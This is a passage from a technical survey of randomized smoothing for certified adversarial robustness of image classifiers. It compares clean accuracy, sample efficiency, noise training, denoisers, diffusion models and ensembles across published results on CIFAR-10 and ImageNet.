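If abstentions count as errors, accuracy in this test rises from 65% to 69% as the number of copies grows. If abstentions are excluded, accuracy falls from 74% to 70%, because the system abstains on many of the hard images when it has few copies. Both figures can be useful, but a paper that reports accuracy only on answered inputs makes a vote over few copies look better than it is. In a comparison with a base model that always answers, abstentions have to count as errors so that both models are scored on the same inputs. An abstention on an image that the base model gets right is then a corruption, even though the system never returns a wrong label.

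A system could also skip the coin test and always return the leading label. With 100 copies, its accuracy in this experiment would be between 65% and 77%, depending on how often the leading label was correct for the 12% of images where PREDICT abstained.

The clean accuracies in papers on randomized smoothing usually come from CERTIFY, the procedure that also computes a radius. It picks a label from a small first sample, then draws fresh copies and abstains unless a lower bound on that label's vote share exceeds one half. Cohen and colleagues count these abstentions as errors. PREDICT would return a label for the 40-to-12 vote above, but CERTIFY would abstain. At σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, they report 67% clean accuracy from CERTIFY with 100,000 copies and 69% from PREDICT with 10,000. The stricter rule could explain the difference, but two points is only ten images in their certification run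 of 500.

### Why a radius needs more copies than a label

Even if all n copies get the same label, the vote share could be slightly below 1. The lower bound in that case is α^(1/n), which gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001, this is the largest radius that a given number of copies can certify:

| Copies | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
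| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

Most of the usual 100,000 copies therefore serve to enlarge the radius, and a system can drop many of them with little effect on its labels. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, find that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly reduces the radius by about 20% at the same confidence. Clean accuracy should change little, because the share of votes that CERTIFY requires for the leading label rises only from about 50.5% with 100,000 copies to about 55% with 1,000. Only inputs whose leading label has a share near or between those two values are likely to lose their answer.

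### Different numbers of copies for different inputs

A fixed number of copies doesn't suit every input. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that when the system draws 100,000 copies, 10 can be enough to show that an input will not reach the desired radius, which makes the other 99,990 useless. For another input, 100,000 may be too few. The system can't simply draw more and test again, because the first test has already used up the permitted probability of error.

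In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) start with a pilot sample, for example 1,000 copies out of a maximum of 100,000. This gives a rough range for the vote share. A table computed in advance then gives the smallest number of copies that keeps the loss of radius below a chosen cap. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, with a cap of 0.05, this reduced the time for 500 images from 962 minutes to 250.

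Varying the number of copies by input also lowers clean accuracy slightly. An input whose leading label has barely more than half the votes has almost no radius to lose, so it gets few copies after the pilot, sometimes none. There are then often too few votes to prove a majority, and the system abstains. In that ImageNet test, clean accuracy was 40.6%, against 41.0% when every image got the same number of copies and the average computation per image was unchanged, a difference of two images out of 500. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it was 60.6% against 61.8%, a difference of six images out of 500.

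Chen and colleagues use the standard formula for the lower bound, but they include the pilot copies in the final count. Because those copies also determine the label and the sample size, the stated confidence doesn't hold exactly. The error is probably small when the pilot is 1% of the final sample, and larger for inputs that get few further copies. CERTIFY avoids the problem by drawing fresh copies.

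Voráček solves the stopping problem with a *confidence sequence*, a range for the vote share that the system updates as copies arrive. With probability at least 1 − α, every range in the sequence contains the true share, so the system can stop at any time without weakening the guarantee.

One version uses imaginary bets. For every possible vote share p, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next copy will get the leading label, at odds that would be fair if p were the true share. In a fair game, the probability of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. At α = 0.001, the system can therefore rule out any p whose gambler reaches 1,000 units. It stops sampling copies once the remaining values of p all lie on one side of the share needed for the desired radius.

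This method needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image was robust at a radius of 0.5, while an earlier method that tries a few preset sample sizes in turn needed 1,976. At a radius of 2, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. The method estimates the same vote shares with the same permitted probability of error, so nothing in its design should change clean accuracy.

A comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* supports this. All three methods used noise-trained networks at σ = 0.5, and abstentions count as errors.

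| Method | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Seconds per image | ImageNet clean accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 100,000 copies | 63.4% | 9.8 | 56.5% | 123.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | 61.2% | 6.6 | 53.6% | 109.9 |
| Voráček, betting | 63.6% | 1.2 | 56.4% | 24.9 |

The betting method stayed within 0.2 points of the fixed sample and took about an eighth of the time on CIFAR-10. The pilot method lost two to three points, more than it lost in its authors' own tests.

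### Replacing the noisy copies with a formula

The main method proposed in the same paper, from April 2026, uses no noisy images. It runs the base model once on the clean input and estimates how noise would change the logits by treating the network as linear near that input. It uses this estimate to build a Dirichlet distribution over lists of class probabilities, and returns the class with the largest Dirichlet parameter. To compute a radius, it draws 100,000 lists from the distribution, counts how often the returned class has the highest probability, and applies the usual lower bound.

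This formula uses the clean input's logits as the average logits. If the estimated variance is the same for every class, the class with the largest parameter also has the largest clean logit, so the method returns the base model's answer. The method can change that answer only when the estimated variances differ between classes.

This explains a result on CIFAR-10, where a network trained without noise had a clean accuracy of 85.4% with the method's formula at σ = 0.5, but only 8.4% with a real vote over noisy copies. On at least 77% of the images, the formula gave the right label while the real vote either gave another label or could not establish a majority. The formula is therefore a poor approximation of the vote for this network.

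The guarantee is also weakened, although the paper presents it as preserved. The confidence bound covers only the error from drawing lists from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's behaviour on noisy images. A theorem in the paper limits part of this difference when the logits vary little, and the linear estimate also assumes small noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image is not small, with a typical length of about 28. Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs a lower bound on the real vote share of the returned label, and for most of these images that share appears to be below one half. The high clean accuracy is useful, but it comes from largely avoiding the vote, and the usual proof does not apply to the accompanying radius.

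### A cheaper certificate for the same label

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, from November 2026, still chooses the label by vote and replaces only the certification step. In the paper, the standard procedure takes a majority vote over 50 noisy copies of the input, then uses another 1,950 to certify the result. The alternative, ProxC, takes the same vote, then runs the model on one more noisy copy and approves the label if the model's score for it is above a threshold. ProxC uses 51 runs of the model instead of 2,000.

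ProxC sets the threshold in advance on a few hundred unlabelled inputs, using the full certificate to find the ones that might not be robust. It labels clean inputs by the same rule as before, so accuracy before any rejection is unchanged. But 50 copies leave some sampling error. If there are two labels and the more likely one has a share of 0.6, the less likely one wins about 6% of the time and ties another 4%. A further 1,950 copies would usually reveal such a mistake, but ProxC uses only the 50.

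A system that withholds unapproved labels would give fewer right answers with ProxC than with the full certificate. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the full certificate approved labels for 70.1% of images, and the approved label was right for 56.1% of all images. With ProxC, these figures fell to 56.1% and 48.5%. Running the full certificate on every image that ProxC rejects raises the approval rate to 72.4% but takes 829 runs per image on average. This rate is higher than with the full certificate alone because ProxC can approve some images that the full certificate would reject.

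ProxC gives an admittedly weaker guarantee than the usual certificate, which limits the probability of error for each input separately. ProxC limits how often, on average over future inputs, it approves a label that an attacker has changed. The limit here is 5%. The rate can be higher for a particular class, and the limit depends on future clean inputs resembling the ones used to set the threshold.

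ProxC-A, the variant that needs the least computation, takes both the label and the approval from one noisy copy. Because there is no vote, its clean accuracy before any rejection is the single-copy accuracy, and the same photograph can get a different label each time the system runs.

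## How noise level and training set the cost for images

With enough copies, sampling error is small, and most of the remaining accuracy loss comes from the smoothed model itself. For photographs, this loss depends mainly on the noise level and on how the base model learned to handle noise.

### What each noise level cost in 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise level and used the same level in the vote. They used a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one (ResNet-50) for ImageNet. The table gives smoothed clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at three radii. All figures come from the CERTIFY algorithm with 100,000 copies per image, and abstentions count as errors.

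| Data | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% |

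The zeros reflect the limit on what 100,000 copies can certify, which is 3.81σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. (A summary table in the paper lists a certified accuracy of 19% on ImageNet at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.50. The limit there is about 1.9, and the detailed table puts the 19% at σ = 1.00.)

Ordinary networks of the same general kind score about 90% on CIFAR-10. The residual network that Cao and Gong trained got 90.1%, and the ordinary network in Mohapatra and colleagues' tests got 91% on its median class. From that baseline, retraining and voting together lower accuracy by roughly 7, 13, 24 and 43 points at the four noise levels. On ImageNet, Mohapatra and colleagues' ordinary network got 78% on its median class, which suggests an overall accuracy in the mid-70s. The drop would then be about 8 points at σ = 0.25, 18 at 0.50 and 31 at 1.00.

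Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, also lowers accuracy. Cao and Gong cite a well-known version that reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. That loss is similar to the one at σ = 0.12, but adversarial training provides no proof that an answer is stable.

Extra noise is worth the loss of clean accuracy only if the user needs protection against larger attacks. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.50 lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 only from 42% to 43%. Raising σ again to 1.00 lowers clean accuracy by another 19 points and leaves certified accuracy at radius 1.0 unchanged at 22%. For comparison, an attacker in Cao and Gong's tests could change an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's answer by moving the image an average distance of 0.11, less than a quarter of the 0.5 radius.

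More recent measurements at σ = 0.50 are close to those from 2019. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and 56.5% on ImageNet for full votes, compared with 66% and 57% in the table. The ImageNet difference is well within the error of a 500-image test.

Many of the other training methods developed since 2019 aim to increase the certified radius. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, review several that combine smoothing with adversarial training and report that they increase the average certified radius. This average can rise without any gain in clean accuracy, because the radius can grow on images the model already classifies correctly.

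### Why ordinary training fails under noise

An ordinary network can tolerate larger random changes to an image than changes chosen by an attacker. A change of length 0.11 is enough to alter its answer if an attacker chooses the direction, but a random change of that length rarely does. Cao and Gong's CIFAR-10 network kept its accuracy in a vote over copies of each image with random changes of typical length about 0.64.

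Gaussian smoothing uses far more noise than this. At σ = 0.12, the noise's typical length is already 6.7, ten times as large. The ordinary training set contains nothing like the resulting pictures.

Noise-augmented training supplies the missing examples. Each time the training program uses an image, it does the following:

1. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to the image.
2. It runs the network on the noisy copy and reads off p, the probability that the network gives to the correct label.
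3. It computes the loss −log p and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it.

Over many passes through the data, the network is trained on many noisy copies of every image, each with that image's original label, so it learns to classify a noisy image of a cat as a cat.

Cohen and colleagues justify this procedure in two steps. For each training image, they want to maximise the logarithm of the correct label's vote share. Each vote is either right or wrong, so it doesn't change smoothly as the weights change. They therefore first replace each vote with p, the probability the network assigns to the correct label, which approximates the target as log E[p], where E is the average over the noise. Second, they maximise E[log p], which is a lower bound on log E[p] because the logarithm is concave.

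A network can have a lower training loss than another on noisy copies of an image and still do worse in the vote. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives the correct label probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.05 on three noisy copies. It wins the vote two to one, with an average loss of 1.07. Another network gives the correct label 0.45 on all three copies. It loses the vote three to nil, but its average loss is only 0.80, so minimizing the loss on this image favors the second network. This happens because a single confident mistake adds a lot to the loss but counts as only one vote. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training could be improved, perhaps by optimizing directly for certified accuracy at a chosen radius.

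### When training noise and voting noise differ

The usual practice is to train and vote with the same noise level σ. Cohen and colleagues tested this by holding the voting noise at 0.50 and changing the training noise. Certified accuracy fell whenever the two levels differed, and training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much. This makes sense if unfamiliar inputs are the main problem, because a network trained with less noise has had few training images as noisy as the copies it classifies during voting.

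Pal and Sulam measured clean accuracy instead. They trained a standard convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at many closely spaced noise levels between 0 and 1, then smoothed each trained network at several noise levels. For every voting noise level they report, the best training noise level was above zero, but it did not always match the voting level.

These results are compatible. Certified accuracy at a large radius requires the correct label to get a very high share of the votes, while clean accuracy only requires it to win, so different training noise levels could suit them. A finer grid of levels can also reveal an optimum that a few widely spaced levels would miss. But the lowest point on a measured error curve shifts slightly by chance, so the finding that zero training noise was never best is much more certain than the exact best level.

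### Larger pictures can bear more noise

At the same σ, a large picture keeps more of its visible content than a small one. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this by averaging pixels. Replacing each 2 × 2 block of pixels with its mean halves the picture's width and height. It also halves the standard deviation of the noise, because averaging four independent normal noise values divides their standard deviation by √4 = 2.

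Suppose a smoothed model works well on the small pictures at noise level σ. A model for the large pictures can add noise at level 2σ, average the blocks and run the small model's base network. After averaging, its noisy copies have the same distribution as the small model's, so it returns the same labels with the same vote shares, and its certified radius is twice as large.

Shrinking a 224-pixel ImageNet picture to 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, averages each block of 49 pixels into one and divides the noise by 7, so σ = 0.50 becomes about 0.07. This helps explain how a network can classify 57% of ImageNet pictures correctly among 1,000 classes at σ = 0.50, when a CIFAR-10 network with only ten classes gets 66%. The comparison isn't exact, since many ImageNet classes differ in fine detail that averaging would destroy.

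The doubled radius covers only the same visible changes as before. In the larger picture, an attacker has to change four pixels to produce the effect that changing one pixel had in the smaller picture, and this doubles the Euclidean length of the change.

Kumari and colleagues note that the guaranteed limit on the change to each colour value is the Euclidean radius divided by √d, where d is the number of colour values in the image. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 allows every colour value to change by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. On a 224-pixel ImageNet picture, the same radius allows only a third of a step. The higher noise levels usable on ImageNet partly make up for this, but a given σ gives less protection per pixel than on CIFAR-10.

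### A smaller set of rules to learn from

Gao and colleagues explain the loss of clean accuracy by asking which labellings of the training inputs a model can still reproduce after noise-augmented training. They represent a noise-trained model mathematically as a weighted vote among training points. To classify an input x, the rule gives each training input x′ a vote for its own label, weighted by the noise density at x − x′, and returns the label with the most total weight.

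A training input always gives itself the largest single weight, but its neighbours can outweigh it together. Consider the hardest labelling, in which one input has a different label from all the others. With Gaussian noise, the rule can reproduce this labelling only if

Σ exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²)) < 1,

where x is the odd one out and the sum runs over all the other training inputs. If x has two neighbours at distance d and everything else is far away, the condition holds up to σ ≈ 0.85d.

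By the main theorem, every training set has a threshold for σ below which the rule can reproduce every labelling that the original family of models could, and above which it loses at least one. The proof assumes that the original family can fit any labelling of the training inputs, which is realistic for large networks, and that the noise is symmetric, independent across coordinates and densest at zero.

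In 30 trials, Gao and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with random labels. A network trained without noise memorised all the training labels. Networks trained with more noise reproduced fewer of them, and voting reduced the number further. Accuracy on test digits stayed near 10% because the random labels were unrelated to the images.

On four image data sets with real labels, training and test accuracy both fell as the noise level σ rose, and the gap between them narrowed. The smoothed models lost accuracy even on the training images, as one would expect if the noise prevents them from fitting the data. Overfitting would instead have produced high training accuracy and low test accuracy.

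But the theorem does not fully explain the accuracies in the table. It proves only that some labelling becomes impossible, and that labelling may not be the correct one. Neighbouring pictures often share a label, and voting over perturbed copies then does no harm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that in this case accuracy need not fall and learning may even need fewer examples.

The threshold could also be too high to explain the loss of accuracy. If 50,000 training images all lay at a distance of 10 from each other, the threshold by the formula above would be σ ≈ 2.15, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is already down to 83% at σ = 0.12. Real images are not evenly spaced, and a few close together would lower the threshold a great deal. But the loss would have to come from close neighbours with different correct labels, and the theorem doesn't show how common those are.

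### When noise training helps and when it harms

Pal and Sulam model learning differently. They consider two classes, call the training noise α and the voting noise β, and assume that training on noisy data produces the best possible classifier for noisy inputs. This classifier blurs the true label probabilities with the training noise and picks the more likely class at each point. The vote blurs the resulting regions again.

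The effect of training noise depends on the distance between regions of the same class, which Pal and Sulam call the *interference distance*. They prove that if class 1 consists of widely separated balls, training with any noise level α above zero gives a higher error after voting than training with α = 0. Each ball shrinks once in training and again in the vote, and no neighbouring ball is close enough to compensate.

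If the regions are close together, blurring can fill the gap between them. In a small version of their one-dimensional example, inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. Class 1 covers this range except for a narrow gap from −0.1 to 0.1. The gap and everything outside the range belong to class 0. The vote uses uniform noise of up to 1.9 in either direction.

- *Without training noise:* the base model is right everywhere. Class 1 covers a total length of 1.8, but each noisy cloud covers 3.8, so class 1 never gets more than 47% of the votes. The smoothed model answers class 0 everywhere and is wrong on 90% of inputs.
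- *With training noise of up to 0.3:* the blur fills the gap, and the base model assigns the whole range from −1 to 1 to class 1. That range has a length of 2.0, which is enough to win the vote throughout. The smoothed model is wrong only in the gap, on 10% of inputs.

Here the base model becomes less accurate, but the vote becomes much more accurate. If the gap is twice as wide, spanning −0.2 to 0.2, the same training noise no longer fills it. The vote then returns class 0 everywhere, as it did without training noise.

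Pal and Sulam also give a bound for regions of any shape, using a ball placed inside each region. An input deep enough inside its ball keeps the right answer, because more than half of the noise vectors are too short to carry it out. In the simplest case, where each input has only one possible label, the required depth is the median length of the training noise plus that of the voting noise. The excess risk is then at most the share of inputs that are not deep enough. Raising either noise level, α or β, increases the required depth and makes the bound worse.

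This bound is too loose to predict the accuracy loss on images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no ball inside the space of valid CIFAR-10 images has a radius above 0.5, while the median length of the voting noise is about 14 at σ = 0.25. No input is therefore deep enough for the bound to rule out a change in its prediction, and the bound allows the smoothed model to lose all its accuracy. The measured loss is about 13 points.

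The two theories are compatible because they make different comparisons. Gao and colleagues, who describe noise training as a restriction, compare what a model can fit before and after blurring. Pal and Sulam, who show that noise training can help, compare two models that both go through the vote. The one-dimensional example contains both effects. After noise training, the base model can no longer label the narrow gap correctly, which is the kind of loss that Gao and colleagues describe. Losing the gap also allows the vote to get the other 90% right.

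Pal and Sulam conclude from their MNIST and CIFAR-10 results that real images probably have small interference distances. This is possible, but they infer it from the benefit of noise training rather than from measured distances, and the benefit has a simpler explanation. Their theory assumes that a model trained without noise classifies every point correctly, including points that look like heavy static. But real networks need noise training to learn to classify noisy images at all, whatever the distance between regions. The theory has an extension for imperfect learners, but one version of it adds only the learner's errors on clean inputs, while the vote depends on its errors on noisy ones.

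### Choosing a region small enough to cost nothing

Before this work, Cao and Gong argued that voting need not reduce clean accuracy. They used an ordinary network trained without noise and, as described earlier, chose the largest cube that did not lower accuracy on clean validation images.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel, r | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy of the network alone | 99.4% | 90.1% |
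| Accuracy of the vote over 1,000 copies | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Accuracy after adversarial training, no vote | 99.3% | 88.1% |

The claim about clean accuracy holds in these tests. On MNIST, a small cube raised validation accuracy slightly. But how much noise can be added without lowering accuracy varies a lot between data sets. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 has a typical size of about 0.012 per pixel, a tenth of the lowest Gaussian level in the earlier table. On MNIST, fifteen times as much uniform noise did not lower accuracy.

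Gao and colleagues say that Cao and Gong didn't need noise training because their noise was below the threshold. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because the threshold concerns what a noise-trained model can fit, and Cao and Gong's network wasn't trained with noise. Noise training may have been unnecessary because images with so little noise still look like those in the training set.

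The small region protects against some attacks. One strong attack that tries to force a particular wrong label succeeded every time against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only 2.6% of the time against the vote. When any wrong label counted as success, its success rate against the vote rose to 16%. In both cases the attacker targeted the network without the vote and found the smallest change that fooled it, so the altered image ended up just across the decision boundary, where most nearby points still get the right label.

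An attacker who accepts a slightly larger change does much better. Cao and Gong also tried a combination of attacks that keeps the smallest successful change. When any wrong label counted as a success, the combination succeeded against the vote on all the tested images from both data sets. The average change was 0.19 on CIFAR-10, against 0.11 without the vote, and 1.58 on MNIST, against 1.35. The vote therefore made the attacker's change about 70% larger on CIFAR-10 and 17% larger on MNIST.

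Cao and Gong offer no certificate, but the Gaussian formula gives a sense of scale. With Gaussian noise of the same size per pixel as their CIFAR-10 cube, the certified radius would be only about 0.04, even if all of 100,000 copies received the same label. That is less than half the average distance at which an attacker could fool the ordinary network. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (2018) later introduced OptMargin, an attack that produces altered images that keep their wrong label under small random changes and can evade the region-based vote.

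## Denoisers, ensembles and noise chosen for each input

In noise-augmented training, one network learns to recognise the object despite the noise. Alternatively, a separate network can remove the noise first, several networks can jointly label each copy, or the system can choose a weaker perturbation for inputs that need it.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a second network, the denoiser, in front of an ordinary classifier. For each vote, the system does the following:

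1. It adds Gaussian noise to the image.
2. It runs the denoiser, which tries to restore the clean image.
3. It runs the classifier on the restored image and counts the label as one vote.

The certificate still holds because Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows any base model, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. The classifier needs no retraining. Salman and colleagues even smoothed four commercial image-recognition services whose networks they couldn't inspect.

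They trained denoisers with two objectives. The first minimises the squared difference between the pixels of the restored and original images. The second, the stability objective, compares the classifier's output on the restored image with the label it gave the clean original. This rewards the denoiser for preserving the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer is right. A denoiser that met this objective perfectly would cause no corruptions and no corrections. Using the correct label as the target instead gave about the same certified accuracy. Denoisers trained for stability usually did better in the vote than those trained on pixels alone, even though they left strange artefacts in the restored images.

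The following clean accuracies are for a vote at σ = 0.25.

| Base model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10% | 12% |
| Denoiser, then ordinary network | 72% | 60% |
| Noise-trained network | 77% | 70% |

The denoiser recovers most of the accuracy that an ordinary network loses in the vote, but noise-augmented training still gives higher accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy falls from 60% to 56% if the denoiser is trained using a substitute classifier because the real one is hidden.

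Each noise level needs its own denoiser. On CIFAR-10, training the smallest one on one graphics processor took under an hour with the pixel objective and about 10 hours with the stability objective. On ImageNet, training took about 9 hours on four processors, and fine-tuning for stability took another 36 to 42 hours. Every vote also needs an extra network run.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing noise from training images at many noise levels, so one model can denoise inputs at every σ.

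A diffusion model expects its input in the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α sets how much of the image remains. To match this form, the system sets α = 1/(1 + σ²) and multiplies the noisy copy by √α. Carlini and colleagues' model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles σ, so the usual σ = 0.50 becomes 1 and α is one half. The system then runs the denoiser once and classifies the result.

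The table compares clean accuracy with and without the vote. The rows for noise-trained networks repeat Cohen and colleagues' results. Their baseline is the approximate accuracy of an ordinary network of the same kind.

| Data and base model | Ordinary classifier, no vote | Vote, σ = 0.25 | Vote, σ = 0.50 | Vote, σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained ResNet | about 90% | 77% | 66% | 47% |
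| CIFAR-10, diffusion and Wide-ResNet | 95.2% | 83.8% | 65.8% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion and ViT | 97.9% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet, noise-trained ResNet | mid-70s | 67% | 57% | 44% |
| ImageNet, diffusion and BEiT | 88.6% | 82.8% | 77.1% | 60.0% |

The Wide-ResNet was trained only on CIFAR-10, while ViT and BEiT are larger classifiers that were also trained on other images. Denoising adds considerable computation. On CIFAR-10, one A100 GPU ran the diffusion model and ViT together on 825 images per second, so 100,000 copies of one image would take about two minutes. On ImageNet, the denoiser has 552 million parameters, more than the classifier's 305 million.

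### How much comes from the classifier

At σ = 0.50 on ImageNet, the diffusion method is 20 points more accurate than the noise-trained network, but its classifier, BEiT, was already about 13 points ahead before noise was added. Relative to each classifier's accuracy without noise, the loss is about 12 points with the diffusion model and 18 with noise-augmented training. At σ = 1.00, the losses are almost equal, at 29 and 31 points.

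The Wide-ResNet gives a fairer test, because neither it nor the diffusion model that denoises its inputs used extra data. Together they beat the 2019 noise-trained network at σ = 0.25, tie with it at 0.50 and are 14 points behind at 1.00. Replacing the Wide-ResNet with ViT adds 4 points at the lowest noise level and 16 at the highest, although ViT is less than 3 points better on clean images. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to ViT's greater tolerance of the flaws that denoising leaves. A fine-tuning result supports their explanation. After fine-tuning on denoised images, the Wide-ResNet reached 74.5% at σ = 0.50, which closes most of the gap to ViT.

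The denoiser also matters. With ViT as the classifier and a single noisy copy of each image, a denoiser trained only on noise at σ = 0.50 gave 60.1% accuracy at that level, while a diffusion model trained on the full range of noise gave 72.3%. Removing the noise in several steps, using a method that adds no fresh randomness, helped further. At σ = 1.00, it raised single-copy accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8% for the Wide-ResNet and from 50.8% to 54.0% for ViT. The two classifiers are therefore almost equally accurate when the images are restored well enough, and much of ViT's advantage may have come from being better at classifying poorly restored images. This method runs the diffusion model 35 times per copy, so a vote over thousands of copies would take a great deal of computation.

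Voting itself accounts for only a few points. With one denoising run per copy at σ = 0.50, ViT's accuracy was 71.6% on a single copy and 77.0% with voting. At σ = 1.00, voting was about a point worse than a single copy, probably because CERTIFY counts abstentions as errors.

### How a denoiser restores the wrong class

Suppose noise hides the ears and muzzle in a photograph of a cat. Many clean pictures, some of cats and some of dogs, could have produced the same noisy copy. A denoiser trained to minimise squared error approximates the average of these pictures, weighted by how likely each one is. If most of the weight is on dogs, the restored animal looks like a dog, and the classifier, which receives only the restored picture, labels it "dog".

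Applying the denoiser once gives a blurry picture close to this average. Diffusion models usually generate images in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each, and so produce one sharp picture out of the many possible. Carlini and colleagues found that these sharp pictures looked more realistic but often contained invented details, and that classifiers recognised them less well than the blurry ones. They suspect that invented details also explain why their method does relatively badly at high σ.

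Because each copy gets different noise, the denoiser may produce an image of a cat from one copy and a dog from another. The smoothed model outputs "dog" only if "dog" is the most frequent label across the copies.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the restored image as

x + σ(ε − ε̂),

where ε is the noise that the system added, before scaling by σ, and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of it. The classifier therefore sees the clean image plus σ times the estimation error. Their remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on bad cases. They start from random noise, adjust it to make the classifier's loss on the denoised image larger, and train on the result. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) takes the opposite approach to the worst restorations.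 It uses the classifier's confidence to identify images with invented content and leaves them out of fine-tuning. Either choice could be sensible, since a flawed picture of a cat can teach the classifier something useful, but a convincing picture of a dog labelled "cat" probably can't.

Some defences for text use a similar repair step, in which a language model fills in words that the system has masked.

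### Several networks on each copy

In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) train k networks that differ only in their random starting points. For each noisy copy, the system runs all k networks, averages their logits and takes the class with the highest average as that copy's vote. The ensemble acts as a single base model, so the certificate applies unchanged.

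The argument for ensembles concerns the margin, which is the logit of the leading class minus that of a rival. A copy votes for the leading class when its margin over every rival is positive. The margin varies with the noise on the copy and with chance events in training. If each network's margin has the same variance, and any two networks have correlation ζ, then

variance with k networks / variance with one = (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

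The reason is that an average of k margins contains k variance terms and k(k − 1) covariance terms, each divided by k². If the networks vary independently, ζ is 0 and the variance falls to 1/k of its original value, but if they are perfectly correlated, ζ is 1 and averaging doesn't reduce the variance. With ζ = 0.5, ten networks reduce the variance to 55% of its original value, and adding more can't bring it below 50%. Horváth and colleagues apply the formula separately to the variation from noise and the variation from training, since each has its own correlation.

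The average margin does not change. Suppose the margin is normally distributed, with an average of 0.5 in favour of the right class and a standard deviation of 1. The right class then wins on 69% of copies with one network, and on 75% with ten networks and ζ = 0.5. But if the average margin is 0.5 in favour of the wrong class, the same ensemble lowers the right class's share from 31% to 25%. An ensemble can correct a mistake that one network made through bad luck in training. When the networks share a mistake, for example because the noise hides the same detail from all of them, averaging causes the mistake to occur on more copies.

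The measured changes in clean accuracy are small. Consistency training pushes a model to give similar outputs on different noisy copies of an input. SmoothAdv trains on images altered to make the smoothed model misclassify them.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50, one network | Ten networks | ImageNet, σ = 1.00, one network | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-augmented | 65.8% | 69.0% | 43.6% | 43.8% |
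| Consistency | 63.2% | 65.0% | 43.2% | 44.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 52.6% | 52.4% | 40.6% | 38.6% |

Each test used 500 images, so one image is 0.2 points, and only the 3.2-point gain in the first row is fairly large. The ensembles raised certified accuracy more. In the same row, the share of CIFAR-10 images certified at radius 1.0 rose from 22.0% to 29.8%. One would expect this if the vote already classified most images correctly and the ensemble widened the correct class's lead.

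Ten networks take ten times the computation of one, both in training and in voting. Spending the same computation on extra copies for one network would reduce only sampling error. In a worked example, Horváth and colleagues calculated that 50 networks would raise the expected radius by 191%, while 50 times as many copies would raise it by 28%.

The system can also skip the remaining networks when the first few agree on a copy's label. For an ensemble of 50 small networks, stopping after ten agreed halved the time and left the average certified radius unchanged.

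### Why the noise level can't simply follow the input

A fixed σ can be too high for an image near a decision boundary and needlessly low for one far from it. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) therefore choose σ separately for each image. The system starts from the σ used in training, estimates the certified radius from a few noisy copies, and moves σ in the direction that increases the radius. It repeats this several times, then takes the vote at the final σ.

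The standard guarantee doesn't cover this procedure, because Cohen and colleagues' proof compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of a nearby input made with the same σ. If the nearby input gets a different σ, its vote can return a different class.

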